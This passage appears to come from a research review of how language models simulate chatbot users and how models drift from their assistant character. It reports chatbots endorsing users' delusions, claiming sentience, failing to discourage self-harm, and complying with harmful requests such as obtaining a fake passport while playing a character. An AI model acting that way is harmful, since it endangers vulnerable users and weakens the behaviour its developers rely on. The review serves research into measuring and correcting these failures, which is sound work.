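Sol, Sonnet and Opus came closer than Luna to people's sensitivity but disagreed far too often. They also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong. Only Haiku pushed back less than people, and its sample was too small to show whether its sensitivity differed from people's or Luna's. The common description of simulated users as agreeable is therefore too simple. GPT-4o flattered chatbots when it played the participants in PRISM-X, while newer models in Huang's test were argumentative. The studies used different prompts and tasks, so the age of the models may not explain the difference.

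Huang first tried to fix Luna by showing it, before each reply, three messages that real users had written after an assistant took the same stance in a similar conversation. Luna's pushback fell to about 24%, closer to the human level, but it still pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges. Three randomly chosen messages worked about as well.

Examples did help in the shopping study by Meshi and colleagues, perhaps because whole conversations show better than single messages what people react to.

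In her second attempt, Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed with the user. In 360 conversations, Luna pushed back 12 points more after challenges than after endorsements, close to the human difference of 10. Almost all the improvement came from Luna less often disputing the assistant's agreement with its character's mistakes. Its pushback after these incorrect endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, while its pushback after incorrect challenges fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%.

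If Luna's knowledge were the whole problem, limiting it should have reduced both. The prompt may have worked simply because it told Luna to pay attention to agreement. It may also have done little to limit what Luna knew. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) found that giving a simulated pupil a persona did not adequately restrict its knowledge.

### Objecting to a coding agent

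Simulated users of coding agents can have the opposite fault and accept too much. For *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, such as saving a change to the project too early. They ran each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. Each agent's score combined the share of the user's goals it met with the number of messages the user had to send. If the simulated user objects as the real one did, the agent told to avoid those actions should usually score higher.

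With three existing simulator designs, the careful agent won between 50.6% and 55.6% of comparisons, not significantly more than half. One design followed a script of the real user's later messages. When the new agent did something the script didn't cover, this simulator mostly accepted it or told the agent to carry on, and did so at least once in 96% of replays.

Kim and colleagues' own simulator instead records what the user wanted and what would make them object, and checks each of the agent's actions against that record. With it, the careful agent won 66.3% of comparisons. No real users repeated the sessions, so the win rate people would have produced is unclear. All the simulators ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the improvement came from the design, not a better model.

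## Why do language models play users this way?

Training as an assistant probably accounts for much of the wordy, cooperative style of simulated users, but it doesn't explain every difference from real users. Prompts also contribute by supplying a complete goal and presenting success as the normal end of a conversation. A single model trained on many people's messages can vary its wording as much as people do, so the common explanation that one model can't show the variety of a whole population is only partly right.

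### How assistant training could carry over

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to continue many kinds of text, much of it written by people. They then train it to write the assistant's side of a conversation, with helpful, complete and well-organised answers. This second stage includes users' messages, but it mostly trains the model to answer them rather than write them. When a tester tells the model to play a user, it may keep its assistant habits and stay helpful and cooperative, a tendency called *assistant bias*.

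In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues looked for the bias in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 720 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, spread evenly over 24 types, such as programming and creative writing.
2. The model read each conversation and wrote a paragraph reflecting on it as the user, then another as the assistant. It repeated this with three wordings of the instruction.
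3. Another model checked the reflections, and the researchers discarded any that didn't represent the assigned role.
4. They recorded the activations at the start of each reflection, subtracted the assistant's from the user's, and averaged the differences.

If *h*(*d*, user) and *h*(*d*, assistant) are the activations for conversation *d*, and there are *N* conversations, the *user role vector* is

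*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant)].

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its subject should mostly cancel out, leaving the difference between the roles. The researchers could then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations as it wrote:

*h*′ = *h* + α × ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

The strength α sets the size of the push. At α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the original activation.

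### What the user role vector changes

In the first experiment, the model wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 tasks, without being told to act as a user. A judge model scored each request from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information it gave up front. The average score was 1.51 without steering, 3.76 with steering at α = 0.3, and 1.05 with steering in the opposite direction. When the task was to get help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model listed the manual, the parts, the tools and what the finished piece should be like. The steered model began, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture."

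The vector clearly affects how the model writes, but 3.76 may overstate the improvement, since other runs at the same setting averaged about 3.4. In one of them, the judge's score for brevity rose from 1.80 to 4.18 while its score for informality rose only from 1.02 to 1.50, although human raters saw a larger change in informality. Steered requests also reused more of the task description. About 30% of a request's words followed it at α = 0.1, and about 63% at α = 0.3. A simulator can therefore score well by restating its goal briefly, without writing as a person would.

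Jeong and colleagues also derived directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed away from the user role vector, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". The similarities were modest, so the vector isn't just the opposite of helpfulness. "Patient" was among the few traits that pointed slightly towards the user role, so strengthening that role might do little to make simulators less patient.

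The results are less encouraging for predicting when users leave. The model read 735 WildChat conversations and predicted after each reply whether the user would continue or disengage. With steering, it predicted disengagement in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without it. But every conversation in the sample lasted eight exchanges, so most of these predictions were too early. The model picked the correct exchange in only 4.4% of cases without steering and 5.9% at best with it.

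Steering also made the predictions less selective. The unsteered model predicted disengagement in 51.8% of conversations that ended after the assistant failed in some way, and in 27.0% of those that ended normally. With the strongest steering, the figures were 68.5% and 56.0%. In the terms used for pushback, the level of disengagement rose but its sensitivity fell, because the gap between the two groups halved.

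A maths-tutoring test gave a similar result. Steering raised the similarity between a simulated student's writing and a real student's from 2.10 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, but similarity in how they worked through the problem stayed at 3.13. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, while the simulator did so in 39% without steering and 57% with strong steering.

### The user role weakens over a conversation

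The vector can also measure how far a simulator's activations point in the user-role direction, without changing the simulator. In the tutoring test, simulators with higher user-role activation resembled real students more (a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for length).

In 95 longer conversations, this activation declined as the exchange went on, with all four prompts Jeong and colleagues tried: a goal alone, a goal with demographic details, a goal with a description of writing style, and a goal with both. They connect the decline to persona drift. If they are right, both models change during a long drift test, and the simulated user may start to sound more like an assistant while the tester watches the other model.

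The decline could simply come from the conversation settling into its subject, which may change real users' messages in ways that lower the measure too. The study has no matching curve for real users to check this against. The measure also reflects things other than realism. Detailed instructions about how a particular person writes lowered the average activation, even though such instructions can make a simulator more lifelike.

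Most of this work used one model, with smaller checks on two others of similar size. All three had already been through assistant training. The experiments show that such models represent the two roles differently and that this affects what they write, but they can't show that assistant training created the difference.

### Before and after assistant training

Comparing a model with its own base version tests the training explanation more directly. Mehri and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment on writing tasks. Qwen3.5-4B-Base was closer to real users than the trained version, Qwen3.5-4B, on all three of their divergence measures. The result fits assistant bias well, but it covers only one small model and one kind of task.

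Naous and colleagues trained user language models on the same WildChat messages from two starting points, a base model and an assistant. They then tested the models on a separate collection of conversations, measuring perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 27.25 when it started as an assistant and no more than 14.92 when it started as a base model. Assistant training apparently had effects that further training on users' messages didn't fully remove.

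Before any training on users' messages, however, the assistants predicted those messages better than their base models did. Given the user's general aim, the 8-billion-parameter assistant had a perplexity of 21.40 on WildChat users' messages, compared with 48.13 for its base model. The base model may simply have been unfamiliar with the chat format. Assistant training might teach a model to recognise what users write while making it less likely to write that way.

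### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

If assistant training causes the problem, more of it might make a model a worse user. Naous and colleagues report the surprising finding that better assistants yield worse simulators, but their results support only the weaker claim that a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulator. Their evidence comes mainly from two pairs of models, GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 1-billion-parameter one. They report that, on six measures of user behaviour, the larger Llama did better on only one and GPT-4o on only two. In their published scores, however, the larger model in each pair is ahead on three measures and behind on three, though some of the differences are tiny.

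Zhou and colleagues tested many more models and found a mixed relation between general capability and realism. Their User-Sim Index averages the four behaviour scores with one score for the agent's success rates and one for the survey ratings. Different batches of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The researchers compared the index with each model's position on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of assistants. Realism rose with general capability in the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but not reliably in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

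Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the ordinary models that Mehri and colleagues tested, clearly better than their smaller versions. On coding, both had a divergence of about 0.25, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The same Gemini model therefore ranks near the top of one comparison and near the bottom of another. One study used customer-service tasks and the other used open-ended requests, and their prompts and measures also differed. A more capable model may have stronger assistant habits but also be better at following a description of user behavior. Which of these matters more could depend on the task and the prompt. That would explain why neither study supports a simple rule about capability.

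### When the user becomes the assistant

In the extreme case, a simulated user stops acting as a user. Naous and colleagues tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The user asks a question, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved, and lists four options. The assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it gives one. GPT-4o stayed in its role 39% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80%, while the three models trained on users' messages did so 91% to 98% of the time. The test has no human baseline, and some people would guess "beast", so not every failure shows assistant bias.

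Zhou and colleagues searched τ-bench conversations for identity confusion, their term for a simulated customer using an agent's phrases, such as "how may I help". UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Assistant training probably didn't cause this, because Naous and colleagues built this user language model from a base model. τ-bench's detailed instructions may have caused it, as they may have caused the model's front-loading.

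A model can also lose its role gradually. *Echoing* happens when a speaker abandons its role and adopts its partner's language, viewpoint or aims. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) paired three models in every combination, with one playing a client with a persona and the other responding. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing when the client received an ordinary chat history.

| Model playing the client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
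|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

Luo and Laban then changed only how the history identified the speakers. In each model's history, they marked that model's messages as its own and the other model's as its partner's. Human annotators found no echoing in any of the nine pairings, although an automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations.

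Message labels matter because a chat model normally reads messages marked "user" and writes messages marked "assistant". When the model plays a client in a simulation, its own messages may be marked "user" and its partner's "assistant", the label it has learned to treat as its own. Swapping the two labels removes this conflict without changing the model.

Errors in tracking which speaker is which can therefore look like a deep failure to play a user. Training still matters because it gives the role labels their meaning, and the table shows that some models are much more easily confused than others. The rates may not apply to ordinary chatbot tests, because the responder was prompted to talk like a human peer and avoid structured advice, which made the two roles unusually similar.

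Relabelling was less effective against milder changes. Luo and Laban periodically asked the client about its values, ways of coping and motivation, and compared its answers with those from before the conversation. The new labels substantially reduced drift in GPT-4o-mini's answers about coping (Cohen's *d* of 0.75), but made no reliable difference to DeepSeek's answers about motivation.

### What the prompt contributes

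A prompt can produce tells even in a model with no assistant bias. Complete goals written with hindsight, for instance, encourage front-loading.

Endings are another example. Naous and colleagues told the prompted assistants to end a conversation when they believed they had achieved the user's aim. Their user language models learned when to stop from real conversations, which also end when people simply leave. The researchers compared each model's endings with real ones using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and premature endings and is 100 for a perfect match. GPT-4o, a prompted assistant, scored 1.4, and UserLM-8b, a user language model, scored 63.5. Part of that gap must come from the different criteria the two kinds of model were given for ending a conversation.

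Whether a simulated user leaves may depend as much on how the tester offers the choice as on whether leaving is allowed. The prompted shopper in *ConvApparel* could quit when annoyed but apparently stayed much longer than people did. When Jeong and colleagues asked Qwen 3.5 9B after every reply whether to continue, it left too early in many conversations, even without steering. Asking this often may lead even a model that almost never leaves on its own to do so readily.

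But prompts don't account for everything, because simulators given the same complete goal can differ in how closely they follow it. When Naous and colleagues gave three simulators the same 65 coding and maths tasks, UserLM-8b often made demands that weren't in its goal, such as naming a function "rabbit". It added demands at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also varied its pace more, with averages ranging from 2.1 to 6.7 turns, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 for GPT-4o.

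A simulator matches a real user more often when it is given a profile of that person, but it still fails in most cases. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o replay 600 WildChat conversations, first with only a goal and then with a profile of the real person's habits. A profile might include an instruction to write "hmm" when hesitating, along with a quote of the person doing so. A judge model compared each replay with the original. With only a goal, the simulated user matched the real one in 6% to 8% of cases on manner, writing style, information sharing and pacing. With the profile, the rates were 26% to 39%, and writing style was the hardest to match.

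The improvement suggests that the usual prompt leaves out much of what makes a person recognisable. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because 150 of the profiles were based entirely on the conversation the simulator was replaying, though with quotations removed. The researchers also don't report how often two conversations by the same person would match, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Still, missing instructions probably don't explain the low score for writing style, because the prompt told GPT-4o not to clean up the person's writing.

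Short instructions have the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues found that models exaggerate instructions such as "you are an angry customer", sometimes adding stage directions like "sniffling". They also found that the same instruction produces very different behaviour in different models. A person who is angry about a refund still wants the refund, whereas a model may treat expressing anger as the task. Assistant training may cause this exaggeration, because it rewards carrying out instructions fully, so the effects of the prompt and the training are hard to separate.

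### Can one model stand in for many people?

People use chatbots in different ways, while a simulator usually starts each conversation from the same model and nearly the same prompt, which would explain a narrow range of behaviour. But learning from many people's messages gave one small model, UserLM-8b, about as much variety in wording as real users. Naous and colleagues compared 2,000 opening messages from each simulator, using a measure that is higher when messages share fewer words. UserLM-8b scored 94.6, real users 94.0 and GPT-4o 74.4.

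Varied wording doesn't guarantee a realistic range of behaviour. Mehri and colleagues found that on coding, UserLM-8b was further from real users (a divergence of 0.35) than GPT-5.4 was, even though UserLM-8b had been trained on WildChat.

In the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, simulators both missed human behaviours and invented ones, neither clearly more than the other. If narrowness were the main fault, they would miss many and invent few. Mixing models also helped less than narrowness would predict. Drawing coding conversations at random from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the divergence from real users to 0.226, from 0.246 for Gemini alone. After subtracting the ordinary difference between groups of real users, that closed only about 9% of the gap. Two models with similar assistant training may add little variety to each other.

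Correcting assistant bias can even make simulated users less varied. In the tutoring test, Jeong and colleagues gave simulators profiles of individual students and ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly the student's traits came through. Steering the simulators towards a general user made the individual students harder to recognise. The version with the strongest steering came last in 38% to 39% of rankings, compared with the 25% expected if steering made no difference.

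## What in a user's messages moves a model out of its usual character?

A model tends to move out of its usual character when users disclose distress or ask about its inner life, and to stay in character when they make practical requests. The most detailed evidence comes from simulated users. Real chat logs show similar links between what people write and how chatbots behave, but they also suggest that a long chat history affects behavior even when the latest message is the same.

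### The Assistant Axis

Measuring drift requires some way to tell how far a model is from its ordinary character, and Lu and colleagues looked for one in the model's activations. For three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, they computed the *Assistant Axis*, a direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters a model can play. They did this in four steps:

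1. They drew up a list of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had fully taken on the character. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers, which gave one vector per character.
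4. The model answered the same questions as itself, which gave a vector for the default assistant.

If *a* is the default assistant's vector and *r̄* is the average of the characters' vectors, the axis is

*v* = *a* − *r̄*.

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation *h* onto this direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ / ‖*v*‖. A high projection means the model is close to its default character.

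The axis seems to reflect how these models represent characters. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar direction when applied to the characters' vectors alone (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other.

Steering shows how a model writes when its projection is low. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. Steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it wrote, "I'm a coder, and I pray to the god of the code". Gemma rarely claimed to be human, but under strong steering it also became theatrical and mystical.

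A low projection predicts harmful behaviour only moderately well. In another test, a model took on a character and then received a harmful request. It complied more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Which messages go with drift

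Lu and colleagues then tracked the projection through their simulated conversations, in which Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The three models being tested all stayed near their default character in conversations about coding or writing. They ended up much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

The researchers turned about 15,000 user messages per tested model into embeddings and used a regression on them to predict the position of the model's next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

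The figures support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. The messages came from all four subjects, which differ greatly in average position, and an embedding easily distinguishes a coding question from a confession. Recognising the subject would therefore be enough to explain much of the variance, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the latest message from that of ten similar messages before it.

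Messages could move a model a lot and still produce the 10% figure. In a therapy-like conversation, most messages are emotional, so the projection may stay low and change little from one reply to the next. Most of the remaining variation could be noise that no message would predict. A better test would put the same final message after different conversation histories.

The researchers also grouped similar messages and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest projections.

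| Projection of the next reply | Type of user message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Pushing the model to reflect on itself | "You're still hedging" |
| Low | Demanding an account of its experience | "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out" |
| Low | Asking for a particular authorial voice | Making a text "rougher, more ironic" |
| Low | Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Hands that shook in a pottery class |
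| High | Setting a bounded task | "Give me a checklist" |
| High | Asking a technical question | Whether a calculation step biases the result |
| High | Editing and refining | Calling a draft "too buzzwordy" |
| High | Asking how to do something practical | How to set thresholds for automated tests |

The third row shows that a topic can be stable on average but still include messages associated with drift. Most writing requests are for edits, but a request to write in someone's voice asks the model to take on a character.

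These are associations, though one case study shows messages apparently moving a model in both directions. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection, and requests for explanations raised it. After several explanations, Qwen refused half the time when asked to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

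In another case study, a user insists that Qwen is conscious and rejects its cautious answers. When the user mentions that family members are worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality." To test whether the projection affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while keeping the projection from falling below a typical value. Qwen then gave more measured answers and did not encourage the delusion. The messages were the same both times, so the improvement must have come from the intervention on Qwen's activations.

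Almost all of this evidence comes from models playing users, though a person may have played the user in a few case studies. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations may not be fully realistic and recommend repeating the experiment with people. The types of message in the table could well affect models the same way when real users send them, but it is much less certain how often real users send them or whether they would keep sending them for 15 turns.

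### Probing models after real coding sessions

Coding looked safe in that experiment, but *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real coding sessions, found a shift in most of the models it tested. It collected 57 sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for their own work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and each turn could set off many steps in which the agent read files, ran commands and edited code.

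Their method, which they call snapshot-then-probe, copies a session up to a chosen point and adds an unrelated question. The model answers, and the researchers discard the copy, so that one question can't affect the next. They ask the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model then scores both answers from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully like an assistant), and the *drift gap* is

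Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

One question was about the model's favourite programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied after filler that it had no personal preferences, but after part of a real session it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

The researchers tested 23 models on one long session, using five questions about the model as a programmer. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models had gaps of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B barely moved. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap.

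The shift often appeared too early to result from a long conversation. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first step of the session. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by the 25th. The newer Sonnet 5, tested across all 57 sessions, had a gap at the first checkpoint that then shrank slightly.

The content of a particular session hardly mattered either. Ding and colleagues got almost the same shift from sessions in shuffled order and from unrelated sessions, with average differences of at most 0.02 points. The model seems to respond to the kind of text it is given rather than to a relationship developed over hours of work, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for this effect.

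The effect is also narrow. On nearly all the models, answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, did not change. In six models with clear shifts, the gap was 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" and 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?". These models still gave nearly the same answers about what they were, but they wrote more freely about preferences and relationships.

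The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The main judge put Sonnet 5's average gap across all the sessions at 0.17, but five judges gave values from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed about whether this model had shifted. All five found larger shifts in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among the newest models, the main judge found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

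A short exchange could reverse the shift. The researchers inserted messages reminding the model that it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a one-line command. On ten sessions, this raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. That increase is unsurprising, because the reminder practically gives the model the answer to a question about favourites. But a similar exchange about converting units, with no mention of character, also raised the score, to 2.00. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that bounded, practical requests bring a model back towards its default.

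### Why the two coding results differ

The two studies can't show that simulated users make coding conversations look more stable than they are, because the studies differ in much more than who the user was.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but their results agree only for Llama. Llama stayed in character with simulated coding users, and its gap after the real session was −0.03. Qwen was also stable in the simulated conversations, but its average gap after the real sessions was 0.47, and it shifted in all 57.

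Part of the explanation may be that the studies gave the model different tasks. Lu and colleagues measured Qwen while it was answering questions about code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about its favourites and frustrations, which are questions similar to those that lowered the projection in the simulated conversations. Qwen could be a steady assistant while fixing a bug and still give a more personal answer when asked whether fixing bugs frustrates it.

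The measures also seem to track different things. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. The projection recovered, but the judge's score for Qwen's answers fell slightly. They tried this at only one layer and a few strengths, so a different intervention might have worked.

The simulated and real conversations also differed in length and tools. The simulated ones had at most 15 turns and no software tools, while the real sessions were full of file contents and command output, much of it produced by another company's model. A fair comparison would have simulated and real users work with the same coding agent for the same length of time, and then ask the same questions. Until someone runs that comparison, we can learn little about simulated users from the difference between the two results.

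### When both speakers are models

A simulated user's habits may also affect the model it talks to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against another model. Ko and Geiping then embedded each reply and compared where the conversations ended up.

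When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations moved towards an end state typical of that model, whatever the topic. Such a state is called an *attractor*, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same pattern from different starting points. The models still reached different end states when the researchers removed the debating roles and had the copies just discuss the topic.

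In mixed pairs, each model usually moved part of the way towards its partner. Let *s*(A) and *s*(B) be the embeddings of the final replies that models A and B give when talking to their own copies, and let *m* be A's final reply when talking to B. The pull on A is

α = (*m* − *s*(A)) · (*s*(B) − *s*(A)) / ‖*s*(B) − *s*(A)‖².

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual end state, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily moved. All the models also moved considerably in directions this measure does not capture, so the end state of a mixed conversation is not just an average of the two models' usual end states.

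Some of the influence was visible in the text. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when talking to Haiku than when talking to their own copies. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led their partners to flatter more. A simulated user could therefore cause some of the change that a tester attributes to the tested model. But the models in these debates were not playing human users, and a model can pick up its partner's style without leaving the assistant character.

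The best-known attractor appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that over 90% of the model's conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with slightly more enthusiasm than it received, and this built up over many turns. A person who was bored or wanted help with a spreadsheet would probably have broken the cycle.

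### Losing an assigned character

Some research on drift looks at how a character that a model is instructed to keep can fade as a conversation goes on. In an early study, Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of talking to itself. They suggested that the model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows.

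Newer models still have this problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. Another model played a friend who asked about the student's school day. Every four messages, four judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire.

The students' behaviour drifted from the assigned persona, and reminders slowed the drift without stopping it. Repeating the full persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a brief reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Instructions written by a monitoring model to correct the specific behaviours that had changed reduced it by 87%. Those instructions were written to improve the same questionnaire ratings that the study used to measure drift, so part of the 87% reduction may come from fitting the instructions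 to the questionnaire.

The topics that lead a model to leave an assigned role may differ from those that move it out of its default character. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant for older adults that left its assigned role in 160 of 449 sessions. Drift was worst in sessions on physical wellness, rising from 3% of the assistant's turns at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Sessions on social wellness had much less drift, though they might seem more emotional.

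### Logs from people who came to harm

The clearest real examples of chatbots behaving unlike ordinary assistants come from people who had severe delusions while using them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones.

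The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual level, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. Claims of sentience also became more common after users treated the chatbot as a person. These user messages resemble two of the types that lowered the projection in simulated conversations, emotional disclosure and questions about the model's experience.

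This is some evidence that the simulated findings apply to people. But the researchers chose these users because they had been harmed, and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the results don't show how often an ordinary emotional conversation goes this way. GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it moved along anything like the Assistant Axis.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. Its statistical model uses all the earlier messages that endorsed a delusion to predict whether a given message will too. Each earlier message has an initial effect that then decays, and the half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before half the effect is gone.

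| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, consistent with Lu and colleagues' emphasis on the latest message. But only about 22% of that effect remained after one chatbot turn, compared with 76% of the effect of the chatbot's own messages. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, so these longer-lasting effects accumulated. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences.

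If this is right, a user who returns to an ordinary subject may not immediately bring the chatbot back to its usual character. But the estimates show only that earlier messages help predict later ones, which doesn't prove it. A long stretch on one delusional subject could make a chatbot appear to influence itself even if the subject was causing its replies throughout. Mehta and colleagues point out that testing this directly by manipulating a chatbot's replies to vulnerable people would be unethical.

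### The same message after a longer history

Replaying real logs avoids that ethical problem. It also lets researchers test a model on the same final messages after different histories, which the simulated conversations did not do. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. The model replied to each user message in turn, with the original chatbot's earlier replies in its context instead of its own. In some runs, the researchers also included as many as several hundred earlier messages from the same conversation.

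The extra history made several kinds of behaviour worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. After adjusting for how often the original chatbot had already shown each behaviour, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of expressions of a personal bond by about 6. There was no clear effect on sycophancy.

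The latest message therefore does not fully determine how a model behaves, at least in conversations like these. This is consistent with the regression on simulated users, which left part of the variance unexplained and covered much shorter conversations. But a test that stops after 15 turns could miss the additional effect of several hundred messages.

Newer models did better than the chatbots in the original logs, but the raw figures exaggerate the improvement. The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86% of the selected replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. The researchers had chosen excerpts where the original chatbot behaved badly, and GPT-4o scored only 50% when they ran it again. The fall from 50% to 16% is therefore a better estimate of the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. One newer model, a version of Grok 4.20, still scored 70%.

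Like a same-prefix comparison, this kind of replay scores single replies, which have no effect on the rest of the conversation. In a live conversation, GPT-5.4's early replies might have led the user elsewhere, so that the later messages were never sent, or GPT-5.4 might have drifted in a way that GPT-4o did not.

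## Which tells would change a measurement of persona drift?

Simulated users probably distort drift measurements most when they pursue complete, bounded goals, challenge the assistant at the wrong rate or moment, or leave the conversation at the wrong time. Their spelling and courtesy probably matter less. Most of this ranking is inference, because researchers have rarely changed only one user habit and measured the effect on the tested model's character.

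### Experiments that change one habit

The closest experiments concern users who reject the model's answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task and answered each attempt with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." A judge model rated the negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. On impossible number puzzles, Gemma 3 27B's replies averaged 1.5 on the first turn and 5.5 by the eighth. One reply rated about 5.5 included the question "Why is my brain struggling?"

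The researchers then replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" and "Okay". Gemma's average stayed flat, at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary requests from WildChat. So the rejections had caused the rise, rather than the number of turns or the difficulty of the task.

Gemma's own replies made the problem worse. With the full history, about 80% of its puzzle replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn. When the researchers removed its earlier replies but kept the rejections, about 14% did. A challenge can therefore affect later replies indirectly, through the model's response to it.

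*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of difficult user with matched controls, again on Gemma 3 27B. Each row of the table gives frustration scores from 0 to 10, averaged over 12 scenarios.

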